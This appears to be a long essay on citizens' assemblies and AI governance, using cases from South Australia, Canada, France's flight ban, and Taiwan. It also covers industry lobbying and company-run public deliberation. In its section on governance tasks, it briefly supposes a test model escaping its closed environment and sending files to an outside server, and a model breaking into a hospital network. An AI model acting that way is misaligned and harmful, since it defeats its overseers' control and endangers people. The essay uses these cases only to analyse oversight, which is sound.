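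In South Australia, a royal commission estimated that storing other countries' nuclear waste could earn the state $100 billion more than it cost. The premier, Jay Weatherill, arranged for a citizens' jury of 52 people to read the commission's report in mid-2016 and identify the issues the public should discuss. A larger jury then met for six days over three weekends to decide under what circumstances, if any, the state could accept the waste. Press reports usually put its size at 350, but *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) gives 328. Carson was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which designed the process.

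The majority answered that no circumstances would justify it. A minority wrote its own report in favour of further investigation. Vincent Barry (2025) recalls in *Reclaiming the normative power of law* that other jurors heckled the minority when it presented the report.

The worst dispute was about witnesses. *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (Manning, 2016) describes how jurors took home short biographies of 160 possible experts, compiled by a group of interested organisations. By Manning's count, five of the twelve organisations opposed the plan and only a couple supported it. The next day jurors added 40 names, which went up on a wall without biographies, and each juror voted with five stickers. The vote produced no economist who could explain the royal commission's financial model, so democracyCo, the company running the jury, added speakers. An economist who had overseen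 the modelling got 12 minutes, while economists who opposed the plan had more than 100 minutes over the day.

Manning is not neutral, since he was a witness himself and wanted the state to keep investigating the plan. But the official advisory board, which was meant to ensure a fair process, also raised concerns about the selection of witnesses and pressure on jurors, according to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016). Some jurors made the opposite complaint, accusing democracyCo of interfering with their choice of witnesses (InDaily, *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process*, 2016).

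Manning suspects that people who hate nuclear power were keener to volunteer. Carson replies that about 5% of the jurors held strong views, much as in the wider population, but she agrees that a faction formed. Some jurors stuck red dots on their name tags to signal that they would vote no whatever they heard, and the organisers received about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. In Korea, the members filled in a questionnaire and had no common text to argue over, which may partly explain why nothing similar is on record there.

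Carson also blames the timetable. The government allowed six months for a consultation that she thinks needed two years, and speakers spent the first day explaining how the royal commission had worked instead of what the state would build. With hindsight, she would have held seven local juries of 40 to 50 people and then brought them together.

Within days of the verdict, the opposition Liberals withdrew their support for the plan (InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016)). Weatherill promised a referendum without setting a date, but in June 2017 he declared the plan dead because it lacked bipartisan support (InDaily's *“There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this”*). The jury may have made it easier for the opposition to end the plan, but it did not end the plan by itself.

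Weatherill still thought he had learned from the jury that the wider community expected Aboriginal people to be comfortable with the plan first. Jurors could reach that judgement without a financial model, but they were much less well equipped to assess the $100 billion estimate, because they heard so little from the people who had produced it.

### Canadian assemblies on online platforms

Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression dealt with a subject closer to AI, because the companies they discussed held much of the evidence. The first assembly had 42 members, chosen by lottery from every province and territory. The Public Policy Forum, a think tank, paired it with a seven-member expert commission that included a former chief justice. For the next assembly, on disinformation, organisers drew 42 members from more than 600 volunteers (Public Policy Forum's *Recommendations to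 Strengthen Canada’s Response to New Digital Technologies*). Over the three assemblies, more than 90 people gave about 6,000 hours (Public Policy Forum's *Citizens’ Assembly on Democratic Expression*), or roughly 65 each.

According to Barry and colleagues, the members called for a regulator of digital services, an ombudsperson and more openness about decisions made by algorithms. The final report, Public Policy Forum's *Citizens’ Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022), adds that users should own their data, which would change how the companies make money. These recommendations all concern who should have power over the platforms. The members did not try to design software, and they could make these decisions without seeing the companies' code.

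In February 2024 the Canadian government introduced an online harms bill that would have created a digital safety commission and an ombudsperson. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The commission resembled the regulator that the assemblies wanted, but the government may have modelled it on Australia's existing online safety commissioner.

### What frontier AI adds

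An assembly on frontier AI would have much less evidence that outsiders could check. In Korea, independent experts could verify the figures that each side used, and in South Australia the royal commission had published its work. With frontier AI, the companies that build the models run most of the tests, keep the records and decide what to publish. Government institutes and other outside testers examine some models, but usually on terms agreed with the developer. An assembly's fact-checkers could confirm that a company had made a claim, but often could not tell whether it was true.

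Some results would also be dangerous to publish. A detailed report on how a model broke into a hospital's computer network could serve as instructions for doing it again. Members could promise secrecy, but the risk of a leak grows with the size of the group. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be 80% in an assembly of 160, the size of the Bundestag's, and 11% in a group of twelve. An assembly could therefore let twelve members read the confidential material and report back. The others would then have to trust those twelve, which is the kind of deference Lafont objects to, on a smaller scale.

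Experts also disagree about the basic risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Nuclear experts disagree too, but they have decades of accident records, whereas there are no past cases of the AI outcomes that worry people most.

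This makes choosing witnesses harder than it was in South Australia. The Korean committee had two clear sides and gave them equal time. The debate about AI includes people who fear catastrophe, people who think that fear distracts from present harms, companies that want to sell the technology, and researchers who want it freely available. Giving every camp equal time suggests that each is equally likely to be right, but an organiser who divides the time by how many experts hold each view first has to decide who counts as an expert.

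### How much can change in fifteen months

If an assembly meets for nine months and the government then has six months to reply, as in Scotland, AI models could improve for 15 months before the reply. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires models to succeed 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

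If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 3.75 times in fifteen months and grows about 13-fold (2³·⁷⁵). If a model could handle one-hour tasks when the members first met, its successors would handle 13-hour tasks by the time the government replied. The table also gives the growth over three months because the Korean process took about that long, from the committee's first work in late July to its report on 20 October.

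| Assumed doubling time | Growth over 15 months | Growth over 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 4 months | 13-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 89 days | 35-fold | 2-fold |

METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a range the best models had already reached. In March it had also corrected an error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, although at a four-month doubling time that shifts the trend by only about six weeks. Most importantly, time horizons don't measure danger. The tasks are mostly software work, so a 13-fold increase in time horizon does not mean a model is 13 times more harmful.

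The government's reply is also only an early step toward a law. Ireland's abortion law took about 26 months from the assembly's first meeting to the president's signature. A recommendation that names a particular model or test score could easily be out of date by then, but one that companies get an outside tester's approval before releasing their most capable models would probably still make sense, because it does not depend on what those models can do.

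A faster assembly would reduce the problem. Korea's finished in three months, but it had a yes-or-no question about an object everyone could describe, and its members still wanted more time. South Australia's jury was also short of time and ended up divided.

### Four tasks that people call governing AI

The difficulties above affect some tasks much more than others. An assembly might be asked to set values and acceptable levels of risk, diagnose a technical incident, choose an emergency response, or review afterwards whether institutions acted properly.

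Assemblies are best suited to setting values and acceptable risk. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* argued that the decision on the reactors was not just technical, and that officials deciding alone would have to apply somebody's values. Decisions about AI also depend on values. For example, if tests cannot rule out that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, an assembly could decide whether the company must prove that the model is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous. It could not determine how likely the model is to help. Members could learn why experts disagree about that, but their vote would add no information about the model.

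Expert disagreement does not always affect whether a model may be released. Suppose some experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a model at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 100,000. If members will accept no more than 1 in a million, both estimates are too high and the company may not release it. If they will accept 1 in 10,000, the decision depends on which experts are right. The assembly cannot settle that, but it can say what should happen in the meantime, for example that the regulator should use the more pessimistic estimate until better tests exist.

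Members could also set the terms for using people's data. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose assemblies chosen by lottery that would decide whether, and on what conditions, companies may use this data, including to train AI models. They argue that asking people individually does not work, partly because one person's data often reveals things about others.

Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. If a model under test gets out of its closed environment and sends files to an outside server, engineers need to find out within hours or days how it got out and whether other copies can do the same. The records they need may describe a security hole that is still open, which could make them unsafe to share with an assembly. Nobody can set up an assembly that fast, but one that met beforehand could decide which incidents companies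 must report, how quickly, and when the public has a right to know.

In an emergency, someone has to decide within hours whether to switch a model off. An assembly could not make that decision well, but it could set limits on those who do. For instance, it could decide whether a regulator may shut down a model that hospitals rely on before it has proof of danger, and how many days the shutdown may last without a court's approval. People who could be harmed by either a shutdown or a delay are well placed to weigh this.

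A government could also pause a project before asking an assembly about it, as Moon did in Korea. He stopped construction and then asked the public whether to resume, so the members could take a month over a decision that had already begun to cost money. This works only if the pause is reversible and doesn't prejudge the answer. Critics said that Moon's halt put pressure on the members to abandon the reactors, but the members recommended resuming construction. Stopping an AI model would have drawbacks too, since competitors would carry on.

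An assembly is nearly as well suited to reviewing what institutions did as to setting values. Months after an incident, engineers have usually closed the security hole, so more of the evidence is safe to show, and speed no longer matters much. Much like a trial jury, an assembly could judge whether the company and the regulator kept to the rules they had agreed, and whether they told the public soon enough. It could not reliably say whether a different training method would have prevented the incident. Trial juries do face questions like that, with experts on both sides, but they usually have evidence that courts can force the parties to hand over. Assembly members would also know how things turned out, and people tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly.

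The four tasks overlap because a company can present a value judgement as a technical finding. For example, the claim "The model is safe enough to release" combines an estimate of the risk with a view of how much risk is acceptable. An assembly that accepted the whole claim as expertise would give up its say on how much risk is acceptable, which is the part it is best able to judge.

### Parliaments face the same difficulties

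Defenders of assemblies can reply that elected politicians don't understand frontier AI either. Few members of parliament have worked on it, companies can also refuse to show them test results, and the experts who brief them disagree in the same ways. Parliaments don't always take more care than assemblies, either. Vincent Barry reports that Australia's federal government passed 30 bills in two days in November 2024, and that interested groups once had a month over Christmas to scrutinise a legislative package of more than 1,000 pages. A juror in South Australia spent six days on one question, which is more than most politicians can give to most bills.

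This reply is right about individual competence but works less well for institutions, because parliaments have powers that assemblies usually lack. Parliamentary committees can often summon witnesses, demand documents, hear evidence in closed session, and call on permanent staff. Most importantly, a parliament can change a law the following year if the technology has changed, but a temporary assembly will have disbanded by then.

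A parliament could lend an assembly most of these powers. The committee that commissions the assembly could demand documents on its behalf and let a few members read the confidential ones. It could also reconvene the members after a year, as the Dutch climate assembly plans to do, or refer the subject to a permanent assembly. But if a parliament cannot get the test results itself, it would first need a law requiring companies to disclose them to a public body.

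## Industry lobbying before, during and after an assembly

An AI company can limit what an assembly learns by withholding test results. Like any organised group that stands to lose from a recommendation, it can also try to influence the result at each stage. Before the lottery, it can press the commissioning body for a narrower question. During the sessions, it can offer the organisers speakers or money. After the report, it can lobby the ministry that drafts the bill, then the members of parliament who amend it, and finally the officials who write the detailed rules.

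Guerrero relies on the fact that members chosen by lottery have no campaigns to fund and soon leave. This protects an assembly from lobbying only until it hands over its report. The minister who receives the report wants to be re-elected, and the officials who work on it will deal with the same companies for years.

French business did not take the climate convention seriously at first, according to *Lobbys contre citoyens* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021), a report for a watchdog that campaigns against corporate influence. The report says the industries concerned began an all-out offensive after President Macron promised in June 2020 to pass on 146 of the proposals. The convention is therefore weak evidence that an assembly chosen by lottery can resist lobbying, because few companies saw a reason to lobby it while it was meeting.

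### How a flight ban shrank from thirty routes to three

The Convention citoyenne pour le climat wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 on routes where a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours at a satisfactory price. Its *Limiter les effets néfastes du transport aérien* cited a February 2020 government decision that civil servants should no longer fly on official trips that took four hours or less by train.

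The government soon chose a lower threshold for everyone else. On 29 April 2020, almost two months before the convention reported, the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, made a €7 billion rescue of Air France conditional on the airline no longer competing with trains on short domestic routes (Railway Gazette, 2020). The condition applied where the train took less than two and a half hours, because Le Maire saw "no justification for taking a plane" on those routes (BBC News, *Coronavirus aid*, 2020). He exempted flights that took passengers to a hub airport for a connection (Aviation Week, *Air France told by government to ‘drastically’ cut domestic flying*).

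On 12 September 2020 officials held a three-hour meeting on the convention's aviation proposals. *Réunion de concertation « Trafic Aérien »* (2020), by France's civil aviation authority (DGAC), lists 41 organisations that took part. About 18 were airlines, airports, or trade bodies for aviation and travel, 11 were trade unions, three were environmental groups, and one was an association of the convention's own members. The DGAC estimated that a four-hour rule would end 30 routes, which carried 7.4 million passengers and emitted 530,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. A two-and-a-half-hour rule would end eight routes and cut emissions by 180,000 tonnes a year.

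The government's bill of February 2021 set the threshold at two and a half hours and exempted flights that mainly carried connecting passengers. Opponents of the change claimed in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 4427* that the bill would cut emissions from flights within mainland France by 2.2%, compared with 33% for a four-hour rule without the exemption. If these figures are comparable with the aviation authority's, the lower threshold removed about two thirds of the reduction, and the exemption removed about four fifths of the rest.

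Parliament kept the government's time limit. It rejected the three-hour limit that Leseul, Garot and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Amendement n° 5988*. It also rejected *Amendement n° 4961*, in which Lagleize, Pupponi and colleagues proposed deleting the ban because they doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The law of August 2021 left the details to a decree.

Before the decree could take effect, a group of airlines and a group of airports complained to the European Commission that the ban was ineffective, disproportionate and discriminatory. The Commission barred France from applying the ban during an examination that lasted until December 2022. France withdrew the exemption for connecting flights, which, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2358* (2022), would have favoured airlines that run hubs over those that fly only from point to point.

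The decree nevertheless spared most of the hub flights. Where the larger of the two airports has its own high-speed station, officials measure the train journey from that station instead of from the city. A ban also requires that train passengers can spend more than eight hours at their destination and return the same day. The train to Bordeaux takes about three and a half hours from the station at Paris-Charles de Gaulle, so the flight from that airport stayed legal. Only three routes met all the conditions for a ban, those from Paris's other main airport, Orly, to Bordeaux, Lyon and Nantes. The ban took effect on 23 May 2023, according to Curto News.

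| Version | Routes banned | CO2 from those flights (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Convention: train under 4 hours | 30 | 530,000 |
| Train under 2½ hours, no exemptions | 8 | 180,000 |
| Decree of 2023 | 3 | 55,000 |

The last row uses a figure that France gave the Commission, probably calculated differently from the other two. Even so, the decree covered about a tenth of the routes and emissions that the convention had targeted. Air France had already closed the three routes as a condition of its rescue, so the law's main effect was to stop other airlines from reopening them.

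### How much of this was lobbying?

The airlines did lobby. Verheecke and Petitjean report that Air France hired a firm, Batout Guilbaud, to work on the convention's proposals. In August 2020 the firm's two founders published an article in *Le Monde* calling for a prudent, unsentimental ecological transition, without mentioning that Air France was their main client. The newspaper described them as entrepreneurs. The airlines' international association, IATA, had hired the public relations company FleishmanHillard. The aerospace manufacturer Safran invited some of the convention's members to visit a factory.

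The industry also benefited from an official estimate that the four-hour rule would eliminate nearly 70,000 jobs. Verheecke and Petitjean attribute this figure to the convention's proposed levy on air tickets, but the aviation authority's paper gives it for the four-hour rule and estimates 120,000 to 150,000 job losses for the levy. Both estimates work out to roughly one job for every hundred passengers lost. If the officials used a ratio like that, they treated someone who takes the train from Lyon to Paris instead of flying the same as a foreign tourist who never comes to France. They acknowledged that rail might gain some of the lost activity but did not subtract this from their estimates.

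Lobbying against the convention's report cannot explain the two-and-a-half-hour threshold, because Le Maire announced it before the convention had proposed anything. The government later extended the rule from Air France to all airlines, as Aviation Week's *European Commission Approves French Domestic Short-Flight Ban* describes. Air France may have influenced the threshold while negotiating its rescue, but there is no published evidence of this.

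The government also had its own reasons to protect the airline. It was lending Air France €3 billion and guaranteeing another €4 billion, and it was the largest shareholder in the parent group, with 14.3% of the capital according to the European Commission's review of the aid. The trade unions wanted to protect jobs. *Transport aérien et environnement* (2021), by the metalworkers' federation FTM-CGT, argued that the ban would do little for the climate and would harm employment. The federation also accused Air France of using the ban to move work to its low-cost subsidiary, Transavia.

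Industry influence on the decree is harder to judge. In *Le rail contre l'avion, ou comment un décret peut stériliser une loi*, Durain (2023), who writes under a pseudonym as a senior civil servant, blames the airline lobby for the decree's criteria but documents no meeting or letter. He argues that most passengers who land at Charles de Gaulle without a connection are going to Paris, so officials should have measured train journeys from the city's stations rather than the airport's. But the aviation authority estimated that nearly two thirds of the passengers on the eight routes were changing planes. Without those flights, some of them might have connected through Frankfurt or Amsterdam instead, which would have saved no carbon. The government therefore had a reasonable argument for the station rule, though the rule also greatly benefited Air France.

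The complaint to Brussels is the clearest record of the industry's influence. It preceded a delay of more than a year and the loss of an exemption that had favoured one kind of airline over another. Lobbying probably also helped prevent parliament from returning to four hours, though how much is unclear.

The advertising industry did claim success. The convention had wanted to ban advertising for products with high emissions, but the bill banned only direct advertising for fossil fuels. Verheecke and Petitjean quote Mercedes Erra, an executive at the advertising group Havas, who said the industry's campaign had managed to "convert" the politicians. But advertising executives have a reason to exaggerate their influence, because they sell persuasion.

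### How interest groups see mini-publics

Hendriks, who developed the idea of designed coupling, also studied why organised groups support or resist mini-publics. In work from 2002 and 2006, she argued that groups with an established role in policymaking tend to oppose newcomers because they see influence as fixed and expect to lose whatever citizens gain. Patient groups had this worry about NHS Citizen.

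*Coupling mini-publics to collaborative governance*, a preliminary draft by Vrydagh, Devillers and Reuchamps, tests the idea in French-speaking Belgium. Between 2015 and 2018 the government there negotiated a school reform with teachers' unions, parents' associations and the organisations that run schools, and also held three mini-publics. In 2016 a panel of 24 randomly selected citizens spent three weekends on priorities for education, and 81 people met for a day to discuss making pupils repeat a year. In 2018, 116 people, mostly teachers, chose between versions of the curriculum. The researchers surveyed 105 of the 221 participants and 82 of the 251 representatives of organised groups, and interviewed 11 of the main representatives.

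The researchers expected hostility from the groups but found mostly indifference. About 80% of the groups' representatives had heard of the mini-publics, but only 26% had read a final report and 13% had followed the results closely. About 10% agreed that the recommendations should have the force of law, 25% disagreed and 65% took no position. More than half thought that citizens should meet like this again.

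The interviewees were less favourable. Union representatives said they already spoke for the people concerned, and one suspected that the minister wanted publicity. Another interviewee compared the discussions to football fans replaying a match. But practical failures did as much damage as these attitudes. Representatives had about 350 pages of reports to read in a week, and one said the report on repeating a year arrived after the decision.

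Support for binding power was lower at events where participants had more at stake personally. Eight of the ten citizens from the first panel who answered wanted the recommendations to have the same force as laws, compared with half of those at the second event and 29% at the third, where most participants were teachers. The draft suggests that high stakes led the teachers to defend their own positions, and that many resented being consulted so late. But ten people is a very small sample, and the events also differed in length, publicity and how much the minister had already decided.

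This research shows that an assembly can lose influence because organised groups never read its work. It is weaker evidence of how companies would react to a threat to their business. Teachers' unions could safely ignore recommendations that had little effect on the negotiations, but the drinks industry in New South Wales reportedly won the premier's promise before the citizens' jury on container deposits had delivered its findings.

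### The AI industry's money

AI companies are more likely to behave like the drinks industry. Their spending on lobbying in Washington has grown quickly. In legally required reports, OpenAI declared about $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, and Anthropic declared $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Each declared roughly $3 million for 2025. Meta declared more than $26 million for 2025, but that covered lobbying on all subjects.

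Companies that lobby the European Union report their spending in ranges. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, used these reports to estimate that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. The reports do not show how much of this spending concerned AI.

Separately from lobbying, the AI industry spends money on elections, and in some of them it funds opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political fund set up in August 2025 to influence the November 2026 elections, started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who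 want stronger AI safeguards.

The companies also ask for regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical". In March 2025 his company asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws it considered burdensome. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument". These positions are consistent with both sincere concern about the risks and self-interest, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty, and a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small competitor.

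In California, AI companies' positions have depended on what each bill would require. OpenAI opposed a safety bill in 2024, saying that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and the governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic endorsed a narrower transparency law in 2025. Both companies reportedly backed the state's 2026 laws on AI auditing. An assembly that recommended audits might therefore face little open opposition. The dispute would instead be over who chooses the auditors and what they may see, which officials often settle in detailed rules like the French decree.

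Lobbying spending does not prove influence. Large technology companies supported the ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This gave the companies part of what they wanted, but Trump may have wanted it anyway.

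OpenAI's influence on the European AI Act is also impossible to isolate. In 2022 the company told EU officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", referring to its language model at the time. The final law did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk and gave them separate obligations, but other companies and some governments had made similar arguments.

Lobbying may be worth the money even when no one can prove that it works. A company that expects a rule to cost it $1 billion would break even on $20 million of lobbying if that lowered the chance of adoption by two percentage points. No researcher could detect so small an effect from the few AI laws that parliaments have passed.

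### When companies pay for the deliberation

Companies can also fund public deliberation themselves. Meta worked with Stanford University on forums that have since grown into a project shared by several AI companies, and Anthropic has asked members of the public about the principles its models should follow. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues for much more of this. Rose worked at Meta when it began the forums and is now at IBM.

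Rose openly says that companies would gain from engagement, because he expects it to ease public anxiety, which he calls a commercial risk and a threat to adoption. That is a legitimate reason to consult people, but it gives a company no reason to ask whether it should build a product at all. Whoever pays usually chooses the question, so a company can keep that issue off the agenda without interfering in the discussion. The members may deliberate freely and well, and the company can truthfully say that it followed their advice on everything it asked about.

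Rose would let the public set values and priorities and leave technical implementation to experts. This resembles the division of labour that suits assemblies on frontier AI. But in France, the convention set the value and officials implemented it, and their definition of a railway station removed much of the flight ban. If the experts also work for the company, people outside it may be unable to see such a change.

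Rose cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the country adopted new digital consultation methods. The government also changed in 2016 and dealt successfully with the pandemic in 2020, so consultation cannot account for the whole increase.

A broader criticism is that AI companies' interest in lotteries and deliberation reflects a mistaken picture of democracy. In this picture, politics is a search for the best answer among people without competing interests, which appeals to engineers but leaves out the struggle for power between organised groups. Parties, unions and movements last for decades, so their members expect to meet the same opponents again and learn to bargain and accept defeat. An assembly brings strangers together only briefly. By funding research that equates democracy with deliberation, companies may draw attention away from the organisations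 that could oppose them.

Like Greene's defence of parties, this criticism is weaker against an assembly that works alongside them. The organisations that last also include Air France and IATA, and at the meeting on flights they and their allies greatly outnumbered the environmental groups. A lottery gives a hearing to people no organisation represents. The criticism applies best after the assembly has reported. The members of the French convention formed an association, but it had far less money and access than the airlines, and it depended on parties and environmental groups to keep the four-hour rule in the debate.

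### Would the usual remedies have saved the four-hour rule?

The French case is a useful test of four common proposals, because the point at which the ban lost its force is known.

France has a public register of lobbyists, but companies report their lobbying after the fact. Verheecke and Petitjean note that lobbying on the bill in the spring of 2021 would not appear until April 2022, when the law was eight months old. One firm declared contacts with several ministries without naming its clients. Monthly reports naming the client and the clause would have revealed, in time for the debate, the lobbyists Air France had hired. They would not have changed the threshold, which Le Maire had announced on television and social media. Disclosure would help more if ministries also had to publish the submissions behind each change to an assembly's text.

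Guerrero's rule that experts disclose who pays them should also cover an assembly's advisers and facilitators. In France, a university research chair funded by the aviation industry produced a study that featured in the debate on the flight ban, and the head of the aviation authority later joined the Council of State, which reviews government bills. Rules on declaring interests and stepping aside could cover both cases, but not the state's own shares in the airline, because the government cannot step aside from governing. In frontier AI, a strict ban on witnesses with industry ties would exclude many of the people who know most, so it seems better to have witnesses declare their ties and to hear critics as well.

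If AI companies paid a compulsory levy into a fund that parliament controlled, their money would support assemblies without letting them choose the questions. This would fix a weakness of company-run forums. It would have made no difference in France, where the state paid for the convention and the problems came from the state's other commitments.

**A fixed date for a vote** stops opponents from winning by delay, as may have happened to the German food recommendations. The French parliament did vote within fourteen months of the report, but it would not accept even a three-hour threshold and would probably have rejected a four-hour one. A guaranteed vote on the assembly's own text would still have made each politician answer for that choice, instead of letting them support a weaker ban under the same name.

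None of these would have covered the decree. Parliament could have written the criteria into the law, or required the government to show the draft to some of the convention's members, as Anđelković and Tepavac propose for the final version of any policy. The members could also have listed the 30 routes they wanted to close, so that anyone could see that the decree left out 27. An assembly on AI could likewise state which existing models its rule should cover and what an auditor must be able to test. A later definition that left these out would then be easy to spot.

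## Attempts and proposals to connect public deliberation to AI decisions

Governments and AI companies have asked the public about AI many times since 2022, but hardly any have promised to do anything specific with the answers. Advocates often cite Taiwan as the place where public deliberation worked, because its parliament passed a law on a subject four months after an assembly discussed it.

### Taiwan's online assembly and the law that followed

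On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and two universities held a one-day online assembly. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports 447 participants. They discussed false information, forged media and deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio that imitate a real person) in small groups. One of the four topics was whether large platforms should regulate themselves more strictly or the government should oversee them. The assembly was advisory, so neither the ministry nor parliament had to adopt its views.

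Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, says a law against scam advertising began with the assembly. In a transcript on SayIt, Tang says the ministry texted 200,000 random numbers, and that members discussed making platforms liable for investment scams and slowing connections to any platform that refused to accept the rules. Elsewhere, Tang says the ministry then had a complete package to show a parliament in which no party had a majority, and that parliament passed it, including an anti-fraud act in July.

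The dates fit this account, since the cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill about seven weeks after the assembly. According to ECCT's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024), the bill required large platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, verify and disclose who pays for ads, and remove fraudulent ads, or face fines and suspension of their services.

But the government was already working on fraud before the assembly. According to *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a study of Taiwan's response to foreign information manipulation, government and parliamentary priorities shifted fundamentally towards fraud in 2022. The government already had an Anti-Fraud Office, whose director was quoted in the Taipei Times (2024) the day before the assembly. Parliament had voted unanimously in 2023 for prison sentences of up to seven years for fraud with computer-generated images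 or voices (Shan, *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud*), so the parties already agreed that deepfake scams were a problem. Some companies had also begun to do what the law would require. According to Tainan City Government, Google said it had accepted only licensed firms as financial advertisers in Taiwan since 2022.

The discussions did not increase members' support for the law either. Scrapbox's *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a set of notes in Japanese, quotes the ministry's results. After the discussions, 85.3% of members agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 85.5% wanted substantial fines for platforms that harmed it by misusing AI. These figures had fallen by 3.2 and 4.4 percentage points, a net loss of about 14 and 20 supporters. Most members still supported strict rules after a day of discussion,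 but an ordinary poll would have found that support too.

A law on fraudulent advertising would therefore very probably have passed without the assembly. The assembly may still have contributed particular clauses, most likely those on platforms' liability and the power to slow their connections, which Tang singles out. Comparing drafts of the bill from before and after 23 March would show whether these ideas were new. Until someone does that, the assembly's influence on the law remains undetermined, as Pfeffer's team found for 62 climate recommendations.

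Tang also says that deepfake scam advertisements disappeared from social media in Taiwan in 2025. In November 2024, four months after the act passed, the government was still issuing guidelines to prevent about 60,000 fraudulent advertisements a year, the Taipei Times reported. The advertisements may have become much rarer since, but the claim that they disappeared comes from the minister who began the policy, and it needs an independent count.

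### Panels and calls for comment

Belgium held a panel on AI in early 2024, during its rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty residents chosen by lottery met for three weekends and gave their views on what the EU should do about AI. The timing left them little to influence. EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act the previous December, and Belgium's role in setting the EU's agenda ended with its presidency at the end of June.

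The European Commission was in a better position to act on its own panel's recommendations, because it drafts nearly all EU laws. After a three-month process on democratic resilience, about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states gave the Commission 23 recommendations, on themes that included AI, social media, media literacy and crisis preparedness. The Brussels Times reports that the proposals will "inform" the Commission's work and build on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative it presented in November 2025. This does not bind the Commission in any of the three ways. Because the Commission had already chosen its initiative, it can easily pick out the recommendations that support it, and nobody has to explain what happened to the others.

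Most governments have used a cheaper method, the open call for comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such calls: Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI, the US government's 2024 call about models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Colombia's 2024 consultation on an AI roadmap. They listed the respondents, grouped them by how they described themselves, and examined how each government advertised its call, what it told people beforehand and what it did with the comments.

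| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Time allowed | 9 weeks | 5 weeks | 9 days |
| Share of comments from individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Government's answer | Interim response after five months | Report four months later, with no account of how comments shaped it | Final roadmap six days later |

There was roughly one comment for every 50,000 Australians and one for every million Americans. The American call for comments had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. In Colombia, the ministry released the draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. More than half of the responses came from academics. The final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes, although the ministry told researchers that it had used the comments.

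Aaronson and Moreno then placed each country on a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide. All three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but the researchers rated none of them as responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which published a document linking public concerns to measures and set up a temporary expert group that some submissions had asked for. The method also depends on what governments chose to publish, so it cannot detect a comment that changed an official's mind but left no published record.

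Choosing participants by lottery would correct the first fault Aaronson and Moreno found, that most respondents were insiders. An assembly of 150 would be smaller than the Australian sample but much more representative of the population. Officials could ignore its report just as easily, though, unless a rule required them to answer it.

Some US states and counties have begun to try more deliberative methods. Rose lists a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County and panels in Utah. California's Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, an online platform where residents discuss AI's effects on work (Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*). States can pass laws on how employers and public services use AI, so these residents are at least talking to a government that has power over the subject.

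### What companies asked and what they kept

Companies that build frontier models can change them without a law, so they could in principle carry out a recommendation faster than any parliament. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) describes what three of these companies did.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans for a constitution, Anthropic's term for the document that states how its models should behave. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on the public's version and found that in some areas it gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's version. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, which a small internal team had written with input from the model and some outside experts. The experiment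 showed that public input need not make a model worse and possibly makes it better, but the company was still free to write the text itself.

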